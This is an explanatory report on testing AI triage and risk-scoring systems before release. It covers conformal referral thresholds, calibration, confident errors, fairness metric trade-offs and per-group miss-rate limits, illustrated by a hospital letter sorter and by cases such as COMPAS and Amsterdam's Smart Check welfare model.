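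A system can also meet the guarantee and still often fail to give a definite answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts premature birth from the electrical activity of the womb. Its prediction sets included the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes.

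### A gate with two conditions

A release gate for a system that refers uncertain cases to staff needs two conditions. The system must meet the error limit on the cases it keeps, and it must refer no more cases than staff can handle. Without the second condition, a system could pass by referring every case.

Suppose the hospital chooses a referral threshold on one set of letters, freezes it, and tests the sorter on 1,000 other urgent letters. The sorter keeps 800 of them and misses 4, or 0.5%. The exact upper bound is about 1.1%, so the sorter meets the 2% limit on the letters it keeps. It refers the other 200 to staff, who miss 3% of urgent letters. The combined figure is

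0.8 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 3% = about 1.5%,

which is also below 2%.

The calculation assumes that staff miss 3% of the referred letters, but that figure comes from all urgent letters, and the sorter refers the vague ones, which staff may miss more often. If staff miss 10% of those, the combined figure is 2.9%, and the hospital should not release the sorter. The sorter fails if staff miss more than about 5.4%. The hospital can avoid the assumption by having staff sort the 200 referred letters under normal working conditions and adding their misses to the sorter's. If staff miss 6, the total is 10 in 1,000 and the upper bound is 1.7%, so the system passes. If they miss 15, the total is 19, the upper bound is about 2.8%, and the result is inconclusive.

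Most of the workload comes from routine letters. Suppose staff have time to review 200 letters a month. If the sorter refers 20% of the 100 urgent letters and 15% of the 900 routine ones, staff receive 155 letters. If it instead refers 25% of the routine ones, staff receive 245, and the sorter fails the second condition no matter how few urgent letters it misses.

Published error rates for such systems can have different denominators. *CRS-Triage* (2026) describes a system for emergency departments that kept the 80% of patients about whom it was most confident. In two sets of records, it rated 4.7% and 5.3% of patients as less urgent than they were. A rate among all the patients a system keeps is not comparable with the hospital's limit, which applies only to urgent letters. If one letter in ten is urgent, a sorter that wrongly marks 0.5% of all its letters routine misses 5% of the urgent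 ones. *CURA* (2026), a method for predicting clinical risk, reports a more useful figure, the number of missed events per 1,000 patients at each level of automation, which a hospital can compare directly with the staff time saved.

### READY or Not

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of gate on 16 AI systems at the data company Scale AI. Each system answered 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. The target reliability was 0.76, meaning the system and its reviewers together get at least 76% of cases right.

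For each system, the researchers used 375 cases to choose the confidence threshold that needed the fewest referrals while reaching a reliability of 0.81, which was 0.05 above the target. They froze the threshold and tested it on the other 375 cases. A system qualified if the lower 95% bound on its reliability was at least 0.76. Nobody reviewed the referred cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and combined this figure with the bound on the accepted cases using the same method as the hospital's calculation.

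| System | Cases referred | Reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer success rate needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 0.762 | 0.725 | Cannot qualify |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 0.856 | 0.826 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 0.828 | 0.797 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 0.796 | 0.764 | 89% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 76% |

GLM-5.2's policy would have saved the most work, accepting 89% of cases without review. It cleared the target by 0.002 but failed because its lower bound was well below the target. Even perfect reviewers would not have changed this result, because they would have seen too few cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by referring every case, so its reliability of 0.90 is the figure assumed for the reviewers. It used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full referral reached 0.81 on the first half of the cases.

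GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review on the first half of the cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, so it needed about a quarter fewer referrals. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the margin and only 46% without it, because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does so partly by chance.

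The study is good evidence that the gate can distinguish between similar systems, but weak evidence that any of them is ready for use. If reviewers really get 90% of cases right, reviewers working alone would be more reliable than any combination of reviewers and AI, and the AI would only save work. If they get 80% right, the average share of cases referred across all the targets rises from 53% to 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies refer every case. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that referred cases may be harder than average and recommend measuring reviewers' performance directly.

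### Confidence signals when conditions change

Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers the accuracy of the cases the system keeps, provided one condition holds. For any two confidence levels a and b, with a below b, cases with confidence between a and b must be no more accurate on average than cases at b or above. If the condition fails anywhere, some increase in the threshold makes accuracy worse. Doku calls the condition straightforward and presents it mainly as a check to run before release. The hospital can run this check by grouping test letters by confidence and looking for a group that is more accurate than the letters with higher confidence.

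Confidence signals can stop working. Doku trained a model on early film ratings and had it predict later ones, after people's tastes had time to change. One signal measured confidence by how many past ratings the model had for the person and the film. Dropping the least certain predictions in steps of 5%, up to 25%, should have reduced the average error at every step.

| Confidence signal | Steps at which the error rose, out of 5 | Error with all predictions | Error after dropping 25% |
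|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 1.027 | 1.028 |
| Number of past ratings | 3 | 1.027 | 1.035 |
| How recent the ratings were | 2 | 1.027 | 1.018 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1 | 1.024 | 1.001 |

Counting past ratings gave as many wrong steps as dropping predictions at random, and a slightly higher final error. Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help because the signal still ranked the predictions badly. Disagreement among models worked best, though not perfectly. The differences are small, and the evidence on change over time comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, so the order of the signals may not hold in medicine.

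But the mechanism could easily affect the letter sorter. Suppose new guidance makes a common symptom a reason for an urgent appointment. The sorter has seen thousands of letters about that symptom, nearly all routine, so it marks new ones routine with high confidence. None of them reaches staff, and changing the threshold makes little difference. The hospital needs a rule that, when guidance changes in this way, it suspends automatic sorting of the affected letters until it has retested the sorter.

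### Confident errors

Referral cannot catch a mistake that the system makes with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked language models from six laboratories how confident they were in their answers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence between 90% and 100%, its average was about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other text. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

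Unfamiliar cases are especially dangerous because a classifier produces a probability for any input. If the sorter has never processed a handwritten letter, the scanning software may turn one into nonsense, and the sorter may still give it a 0.1% probability of being urgent. One defence is a separate detector for unusual inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to set its threshold so that it flags, for example, no more than 1% of ordinary letters on average. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector may still miss a strange letter. If the hospital knows the test included no handwritten letters, it is safer to refer them all, whatever the sorter's confidence.

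### Guarantees that hold only on average

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the conformal guarantee holds on average over all cases, but not necessarily for each kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which a system meets a 90% guarantee even though its prediction sets always include the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

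*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a model that predicts whether lung cancer patients will die within two years. The researchers tested it on 123 patients, 28 of whom died in that time. The model cleared a patient without review if its prediction set contained only survival. After the researchers adjusted the model's scores to this group's death rate, the sets included the right answer 91% of the time and only 42.5% of patients needed review. But the model had cleared 39% of the patients who died. Most patients survived, so the survivors largely determined the threshold.

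The same thing could happen with the letters if the hospital applied the method to urgent and routine letters together. When a class makes up a share π of all cases, the guarantee for that class can be as low as 1 − α/π. If α is 2% and one letter in ten is urgent, this is 80%, so the sorter could miss a fifth of the urgent letters and still meet the overall guarantee of 98%.

Calibrating on urgent letters alone, as in the earlier example, solves this problem if there are enough of them. When Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for patients who died, the share of those patients cleared without review fell to 1.7%, but 96% of all patients went to review. They had only about seven deaths on average to set the threshold with, and the method needs at least nine before it can clear anyone at α = 10%, or 49 at α = 2%. The study is small, and its results varied widely with how the researchers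 divided the patients, so the 39% is a rough figure. The minimum numbers follow from the quantile rule and apply to any system, and to each group of patients for which the hospital wants a separate guarantee, such as those who need an interpreter.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Seeing the sorter's output may also make staff worse at judging referred letters. If a nurse sees "45% urgent, probably routine" above a vague letter, the easiest decision is to agree. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also cite work that identifies over-reliance as a central failure of human review, and a warning that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

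The average covers many tasks and ways of working, so it doesn't show that referral will fail at this hospital. A nurse can decide on a referred letter without seeing the sorter's prediction, so the hospital should hide it, both in the test and in use, and give staff the whole letter. The hospital can also add old letters with known answers to the referral queue to measure how many urgent ones staff still catch after several months. If staff miss more than about 5.4% of the urgent letters, the calculation that justified the release no longer holds.

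## Testing for disparities between groups

An AI system that sorts a hospital's letters may miss 1% of all urgent letters but 5% of those about one group of patients. Before the hospital can test for this, it has to choose a measure to compare between groups and decide how large a difference to allow. It has to choose the measure first, because a system can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another.

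### The main measures

Suppose urgent problems are twice as common in older patients as in younger ones. Of 1,000 letters about younger patients, 100 are urgent. The sorter marks 98 of them urgent, along with 42 routine letters. Of 1,000 letters about older patients, 200 are urgent. The sorter marks 196 of them urgent, along with 84 routine letters.

| Measure | Formula | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
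| Selection rate | letters marked urgent ÷ all letters | 14% | 28% |
| Miss rate | urgent letters marked routine ÷ urgent letters | 2% | 2% |
| False alarm rate | routine letters marked urgent ÷ routine letters | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | urgent letters marked urgent ÷ letters marked urgent | 70% | 70% |

Testers can express a disparity as a difference or as a ratio. The selection rates here, 14% and 28%, differ by 14 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.5. Statisticians call equal selection rates statistical parity or demographic parity.

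Another measure, calibration within groups, applies to the scores behind the decisions. It requires the sorter's scores to be calibrated in each group separately, so that for every score s,

P(urgent | score s, younger) = P(urgent | score s, older) = s.

Otherwise the same score means different things for different patients.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could hold at once, and that one led to the other. If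 p is a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who have the outcome, then

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate).

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPVs and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false alarm rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

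By the same formula, if the hospital cut the older patients' false alarm rate to 4.7% and kept the PPV at 70%, the sorter would have to miss 56% of those patients' urgent letters.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. Besides calibration within groups, they considered two conditions: that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Let x be the average score of urgent letters and y the average score of routine ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

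p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to y = p × (1 − x + y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold for both groups only when y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result covers any way of assigning scores, so the same conflict arises whether the hospital's staff or the software assigns them.

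*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a system with calibrated scores can still make decisions from them with equal error rates across groups. But the PPVs still differ, as Chouldechova's formula implies, so an "urgent" mark would be right more often for one group than for the other.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Since at least one measure has to be unequal across groups, the hospital should give priority to the one most closely tied to harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three cases. When a screening test leads to a second look, equal miss rates may matter most. When a court decides whether to detain someone, equal false alarm rates matter because a false alarm means locking up a person who would not have offended. When a doctor applies one risk score threshold to everybody, the score is of little use unless it is calibrated.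 Chouldechova adds that equal selection rates may suit hiring or admissions but are hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

The letter sorter resembles the screening test, so the hospital compares miss rates. It can tolerate more false alarms among older patients because an unnecessary early appointment does little harm. Requiring equal selection rates would be a mistake, since the hospital could equalize the rates only by giving early appointments to younger patients who don't need them or denying them to older patients who do.

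The hospital should check where a difference in base rates comes from before accepting it as a reason for unequal results. Researchers judged COMPAS largely by new arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. The hospital's labels have a similar weakness because its senior doctors judge urgency from the letter. If family doctors write less detailed letters about some patients, both the sorter and the senior doctors may underestimate how ill those patients are.

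### Absence of proof and proof of absence

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 urgent test letters are about care home residents. The sorter misses 2 of these and 8 of the other 900, so the miss rates are 2% and 0.9%.

A significance test assumes there is no underlying gap between the groups and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the sorter's ten misses fell on letters at random, at least two would be about care-home residents 26% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.26, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the team could truthfully report "no significant disparity".

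But the upper 95% bound on the care-home group's miss rate is about 6.2%, three times the hospital's limit. For the other 900 letters, it is 1.6%. So the sorter has met the 2% limit for most patients, but the result for care-home residents is inconclusive. A gate that relied on the significance test would also be easier to pass with less testing, because the fewer letters a team collects from a group, the less likely it is to find a gap.

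Like a non-inferiority test, an equivalence test passes a system only if the data rule out a gap larger than the limit, but it requires this in both directions. Suppose the hospital will accept a gap of 1 percentage point. Testers calculate a 90% interval for the gap, which leaves a 5% risk on each side, and check whether it lies entirely between −1 and 1. Here the interval runs from about −0.4 to 5 points, so the system fails because the data have not ruled out a gap five times the limit.

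In large tests, the two methods can disagree in the opposite direction. With 100,000 urgent letters in each group, miss rates of 1.0% and 1.1% would differ significantly (p is about 0.03), even though the gap would be well within the limit.

### How many more letters would settle it

The upper bound for letters about care-home residents would fall below 2% if the sorter handled another 213 of them without a miss. A sorter with a true miss rate of 1% would do that only 12% of the time, so the hospital should plan to test more. Another 900 letters would bring the group to 1,000, the size of the main test, and the same limit of 12 misses would apply. A test of that size, planned from the start, usually passes a sorter with a true miss rate of 1%. If the true rate is the 2% observed so far, testing more letters will not show that it is below 2%.

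The hospital can keep the first 100 letters in the count if it sets the new total before anyone reads more. Even with no misses, 100 letters would have given an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, so the system could not have passed by luck at the first look.

If care-home residents account for a tenth of the eight hospitals' 10,000 urgent letters a year, the test needs all of the group's urgent letters from the past year. If one in ten of the group's letters is urgent, the senior doctors would also have to read about 9,000 more letters to find the 900 urgent ones.

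Testing the gap itself takes even more. For two groups of equal size with the same miss rate p, and an acceptable gap Δ, the number of urgent letters needed from each group for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ².

With p at 1% and Δ at 1 point, the hospital needs about 1,700 letters from each group. If it only has to rule out that care-home residents do worse, it needs about 1,200. Testing gaps in AUROC also takes large samples. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a gap of 0.06 from their limit of 0.05 takes at least 3,000 patients per group.

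### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on a disparity comes from American employment law. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that its selection method is related to the job. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It supports claims under the doctrine of disparate impact, which holds that a practice can be unlawful discrimination even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

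The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. An executive order of April 2025 directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The department argues that the guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

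The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, so the guidelines were still in place then.

Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would not repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a law firm commentary, therefore advises employers to keep monitoring. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing protections against automated hiring tools that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. Employers that use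 these tools should still calculate the ratio, but a result above 0.8 has never proved that a tool is fair, and it is even less reassuring while the law is in dispute.

The rule is a poor limit for the letter sorter. The sorter fails it because the selection rates for older and younger patients have a ratio of 0.5, even though it misses the same share of urgent letters in both groups. Applying the rule to the share of urgent letters caught would be worse. If the sorter caught 98% in one group and 80% in another, the ratio would be 0.82, which passes, even though urgent letters in the second group would be ten times as likely to be missed. The rule also ignores chance. An employer that hires four of ten men and three of ten women fails, but would pass if it hired one more woman.

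### Five points, or a limit for each group

Many fairness tests allow a gap of five percentage points. RISED allows a gap of 0.05 in AUROC, a limit that Bellibatlu and colleagues base on the defaults in fairness toolkits and the "spirit" of what the FDA expects. A five-point gap in miss rates would be far too wide for the letter sorter, because it would allow a miss rate of 2% for one group and 7% for another.

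A limit on each group's miss rate is easier to defend. The hospital already has reasons for the 2% limit, and they apply to care-home residents as much as to anyone else. If every group meets that limit, no two groups can differ by more than 2 percentage points. The hospital can still investigate a gap between 0.2% and 1.9%, but it doesn't have to hold back the sorter because it works exceptionally well for one group.

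Testing each group separately requires more letters. Suppose the hospital names five separate groups and tests 1,000 urgent letters from each. A sorter with a true miss rate of 1% in every group would pass all five tests only 31% of the time. With 2,000 letters from each group, it would pass all five about 90% of the time. The hospital should therefore name the groups for which it has reason to expect trouble, such as unusual letters or a history of late diagnosis, and register them with the rest of the criterion.

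Staff may also serve some groups badly. If they miss 6% of urgent letters about care-home residents, a sorter that misses 3% would break the limit but halve the number of missed patients. The hospital could set a looser limit for that group if it does so before the test and publishes the reason.

### Small and overlapping groups

With 30 urgent letters and no misses, the upper bound is 9.5%, so the test is far too small to show that the sorter meets a 2% limit. RISED reports results for groups of fewer than 30 patients but doesn't count them towards the verdict. That is sensible for an AUROC, which varies widely in small samples. But if the hospital did the same, it could release the sorter for groups of patients on whom it has hardly been tested. It would do better to record the result as inconclusive and have staff keep sorting those letters, or to collect more letters from other hospitals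 and earlier years.

Checking each characteristic separately can hide failures where groups overlap. Suppose the sorter misses 3% of urgent letters about older women and younger men, and none about older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, the miss rate is 1.5% for women, for men, for older patients and for younger ones. All four figures are below 2%, but half of the patients belong to a group with a 3% miss rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Kearns and colleagues with showing in 2018 that an audit of a few groups can miss unfairness to others in this way.

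The hospital cannot test every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics with three values each make 243 groups, so a test of 1,000 urgent letters would have only about four per group. The hospital can choose a few combinations in advance and search the rest for patterns. It should retest any bad result from that search on new letters, because some combination will look bad by chance.

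### Patients whose group is unknown

Records often lack the information that a group test needs. Suppose the hospital has collected 900 urgent letters about care-home residents, and the sorter missed 7 of them. The upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.5%, which passes. Nobody recorded where the patient lives for another 60 urgent letters, 5 of which the sorter missed. If all five misses concerned care-home residents and none of the other 55 letters did, the group would have 12 misses in 905 letters and an upper bound of about 2.1%, which fails. The hospital should therefore find out where those five patients live. If it can't, the result is inconclusive.

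Dropping the incomplete records is risky because they may differ from the others. A patient who struggled to register may be more likely both to have an incomplete record and to receive a confusing letter. Teams sometimes guess group membership from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make a real disparity look smaller.

American employers may soon have less of this information. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. The reports don't cover applicants, so they can't be used to check whether a hiring tool is fair, but they give employers a reason to keep records of race and sex.

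### The largest gap and the RISED results

Testers often report the difference between the best and worst results among all groups. This figure tends to be too high because it compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. If ten groups have 100 urgent letters each and the sorter's true miss rate is 1% in all of them, the largest observed gap would average about 2.7 percentage points and would be at least 2 points in 95% of tests. To see how much of a gap could be due to chance, testers can shuffle the group labels many times and record the largest gap each time.

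The largest gap also grows as testers add groups. On their simulated patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues found an AUROC gap of 0.031 between racial groups, which is below their limit of 0.05. When they considered race, sex, age and insurance together, the largest gap was the 0.059 that made RISED's verdict inconclusive. This gap is between patients aged 75 and over and patients whose race was recorded as "other", although the written criterion applies to one characteristic at a time. Because the choice of comparisons changed the result for the same model, a registered criterion has to list them.

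On real data, the gaps were much larger.

| Data and outcome predicted | Overall AUROC | Largest gap, with 95% interval | Verdict at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes 130: readmission to hospital | 0.636 | 0.262 (0.110 to 0.346) | Fail |
| NHIS 2024, a health survey: heart disease | 0.836 | 0.328 (0.248 to 0.718) | Fail |
| BRFSS 2024, a telephone survey: heart disease | 0.767 | 0.233 (0.164 to 0.272) | Fail |
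| NHIS 2023: diabetes | 0.839 | 0.183 (0.113 to 0.240) | Fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023, a survey with laboratory tests: diabetes | 0.964 | 0.075 (0.037 to 0.141) | Inconclusive |

The sixth set had 61 heart patients in the test, too few to give an interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the Diabetes 130 model ranks patients in some groups almost at random. They also note that its interval is too narrow, because they resampled hospital stays and some patients had several. The interval would have to extend about 40% further below the estimate to reach the limit of 0.05, so the model probably still fails. Small groups inflated the gap in the 2024 health survey. Two racial groups had only about 14 and 26 people in the test set. Without them the gap fell to 0.221, which is still a clear fail.

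These gaps are good evidence that an overall AUROC can hide large differences, but weaker evidence of unfair treatment. Age is a strong predictor of heart disease, so ranking people is harder within one age group than within an ethnic group that includes all ages. A model that treated everyone alike could therefore still have a lower AUROC within an age group than within an ethnic group. An AUROC gap is a reason to check each group's miss rate at the threshold the hospital will use.

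### Why RISED keeps need out of the gate

RISED also checks whether patients with greater medical need get higher scores, using a rank correlation that should be at least 0.70. This check might have caught the risk score that predicted health care spending instead of need. But a poor result never blocks release, because the result depends heavily on how testers measure need. On the simulated data, the correlation was 0.732 when testers measured need by the predicted outcome and 0.599 when they measured it by the number of other illnesses. On Diabetes 130, it was 0.149 with the outcome and 0.762 with the number of earlier hospital stays. The model used the number of earlier stays as an input, which partly explains the high correlation.

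If a team could choose between those measures after the test, it could choose whether the system passes, so Bellibatlu and colleagues are right not to use them in a gate. But without any check for disparities, a system could pass every other test while steering care away from the people who need it most. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest looking for a measure that is independent of the model and its training data, such as a nurse's assessment of severity. The hospital could use diagnoses made in the year after each letter. Before release, it could require that such a measure exists and that someone has examined the results.

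### Equality by making one group worse off

A limit on the gap alone can be met by raising the miss rate of the better-served group. Suppose the true miss rates are those from the first care-home test, 2% for care-home residents and 0.9% for other patients. The hospital could close the gap by deliberately marking some of the other patients' urgent letters routine until their miss rate also reached 2%. Across the eight hospitals, this would put about 100 more patients a year in the wrong queue without helping any care-home resident.

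Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated system can generally equalise only one kind of error between groups, such as misses. They also proved that no method of doing this is better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. In practice, the group with the better predictions loses accuracy.

A limit on each group's own miss rate gives a team no reason to make one group worse off, because doing so can never help another group pass. The team has to improve the sorter for the group it serves badly, for example by adding more of that group's letters to the training data. It then has to repeat the whole test, because Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that closing one gap sometimes widens another.

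### Graded deployment states

Some proposals replace release or hold with a scale. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (OADA), defines five states: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked. A score helps to place a system on this scale:

score = α(1 − D) + β(1 − false alarm gap) + γ(1 − miss gap) + δ(1 − T).

D measures how much the system's results on different fairness metrics conflict, T measures how fast D changes as the decision threshold moves, and the four weights add up to 1. Alsayed applied the method to three versions of a face recognition model: a baseline, one trained on batches balanced between groups, and one trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult cases.

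| Version | Average miss rate | Gap in miss rates | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.9% | 69 points | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced batches | 40.1% | 42 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 50.8% | 70 points | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

The focal-loss version has a higher average miss rate, more false alarms and a slightly larger gap in miss rates than the baseline, but it ends up in a less restrictive state. Its score is higher because the fairness metrics give more consistent results for it, and that consistency depends less on the threshold. Consistency means little by itself, since a system can do badly on all the metrics. The balanced version qualifies for restricted use despite a gap of 42 points because the score is a weighted sum, in which good values on some terms can offset a very bad value on another.

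The scores also can't be reproduced, because Alsayed doesn't give the weights or the score thresholds between states. Equal weights yield 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50. No set of non-negative weights yields both 0.48 for the baseline and 0.71 for the balanced version, which could reach at most about 0.68. Alsayed also gives no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether 0.48 and 0.52 really differ.

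Intermediate states are still useful if each has its own written condition. After the first test, the hospital could define "restricted" to mean that the sorter handles only letters from groups whose upper bound is below 2%. Staff would keep sorting letters about care-home residents until the other 900 urgent ones had been read.

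## Two public systems decided by disparity tests

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tested a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, found that it wrongly flagged applicants from some groups more often than others, and abandoned it. In 2024 British police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software returned the wrong person far more often for some groups than others. They tightened its settings, then loosened them a month later.

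### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, officials may investigate by asking for bank statements, summoning the applicant to a meeting or visiting their home. Staff choose which applications to investigate, and the city built a model called Smart Check to make that choice instead. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draws on the city's code, documents and test data.

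Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In an earlier Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, an algorithm contributed heavily to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city hired consultants, spoke to academics and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Officials in the welfare department believed they could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, according to an extract from MIT Technology Review's investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

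Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each applicant and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The 15 did not include gender or ethnic background, but the city had trained the model on past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias using information correlated with nationality.

The city also had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the original model:

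| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not need investigating (false alarm rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged for investigation. Needless investigations harm people, and the city wanted that burden to fall evenly. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Dutch applicants did worse on that measure.

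The choice is defensible, but it made the gap look smaller. The non-Dutch figure was 1.3 times the Dutch one on the city's measure, while the false alarm rate was 1.7 times as high. The measures differ because about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could flag wrongly. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city's measure would have shown no gap, even though non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for Dutch applicants.

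### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Its experts reinvestigated the cases that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than people with it, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff were. The staff had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

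To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the association in the data between a non-Western background and being worth investigating, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups.

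This success came with a substantially larger gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as one would expect from Chouldechova's formula when base rates differ. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, although the city had not changed the weights for parents. Even so, the City of Amsterdam wrote in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a staff member.

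### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the bias that the city had removed.

Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence interval for the 22%, and a pilot of this kind can easily produce such a gap by chance. If a model wrongly flagged 50 of 500 men and 61 of 500 women, the gap would be 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The reversal on nationality is also hard to explain. One plausible reason is that the weights corrected for a pattern in the old cases that was weaker in the new ones.

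The model was also no more useful than the staff. It mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. If the model's scores were calibrated for an even split and only 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the new disparities would have been harder to fix.

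Before the pilot, the city had judged the model by comparing it with the staff. It could not do this during the pilot because the model had replaced the staff entirely. The hospital could avoid this mistake by leaving a random tenth of its letters to staff for the first few months after release.

In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports' analysis. *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, and mentions growing political pressure as well as the poor results. So the disparities were not the only reason Smart Check ended. Officials would have had a harder decision if the model had been biased but had caught twice as many faulty applications.

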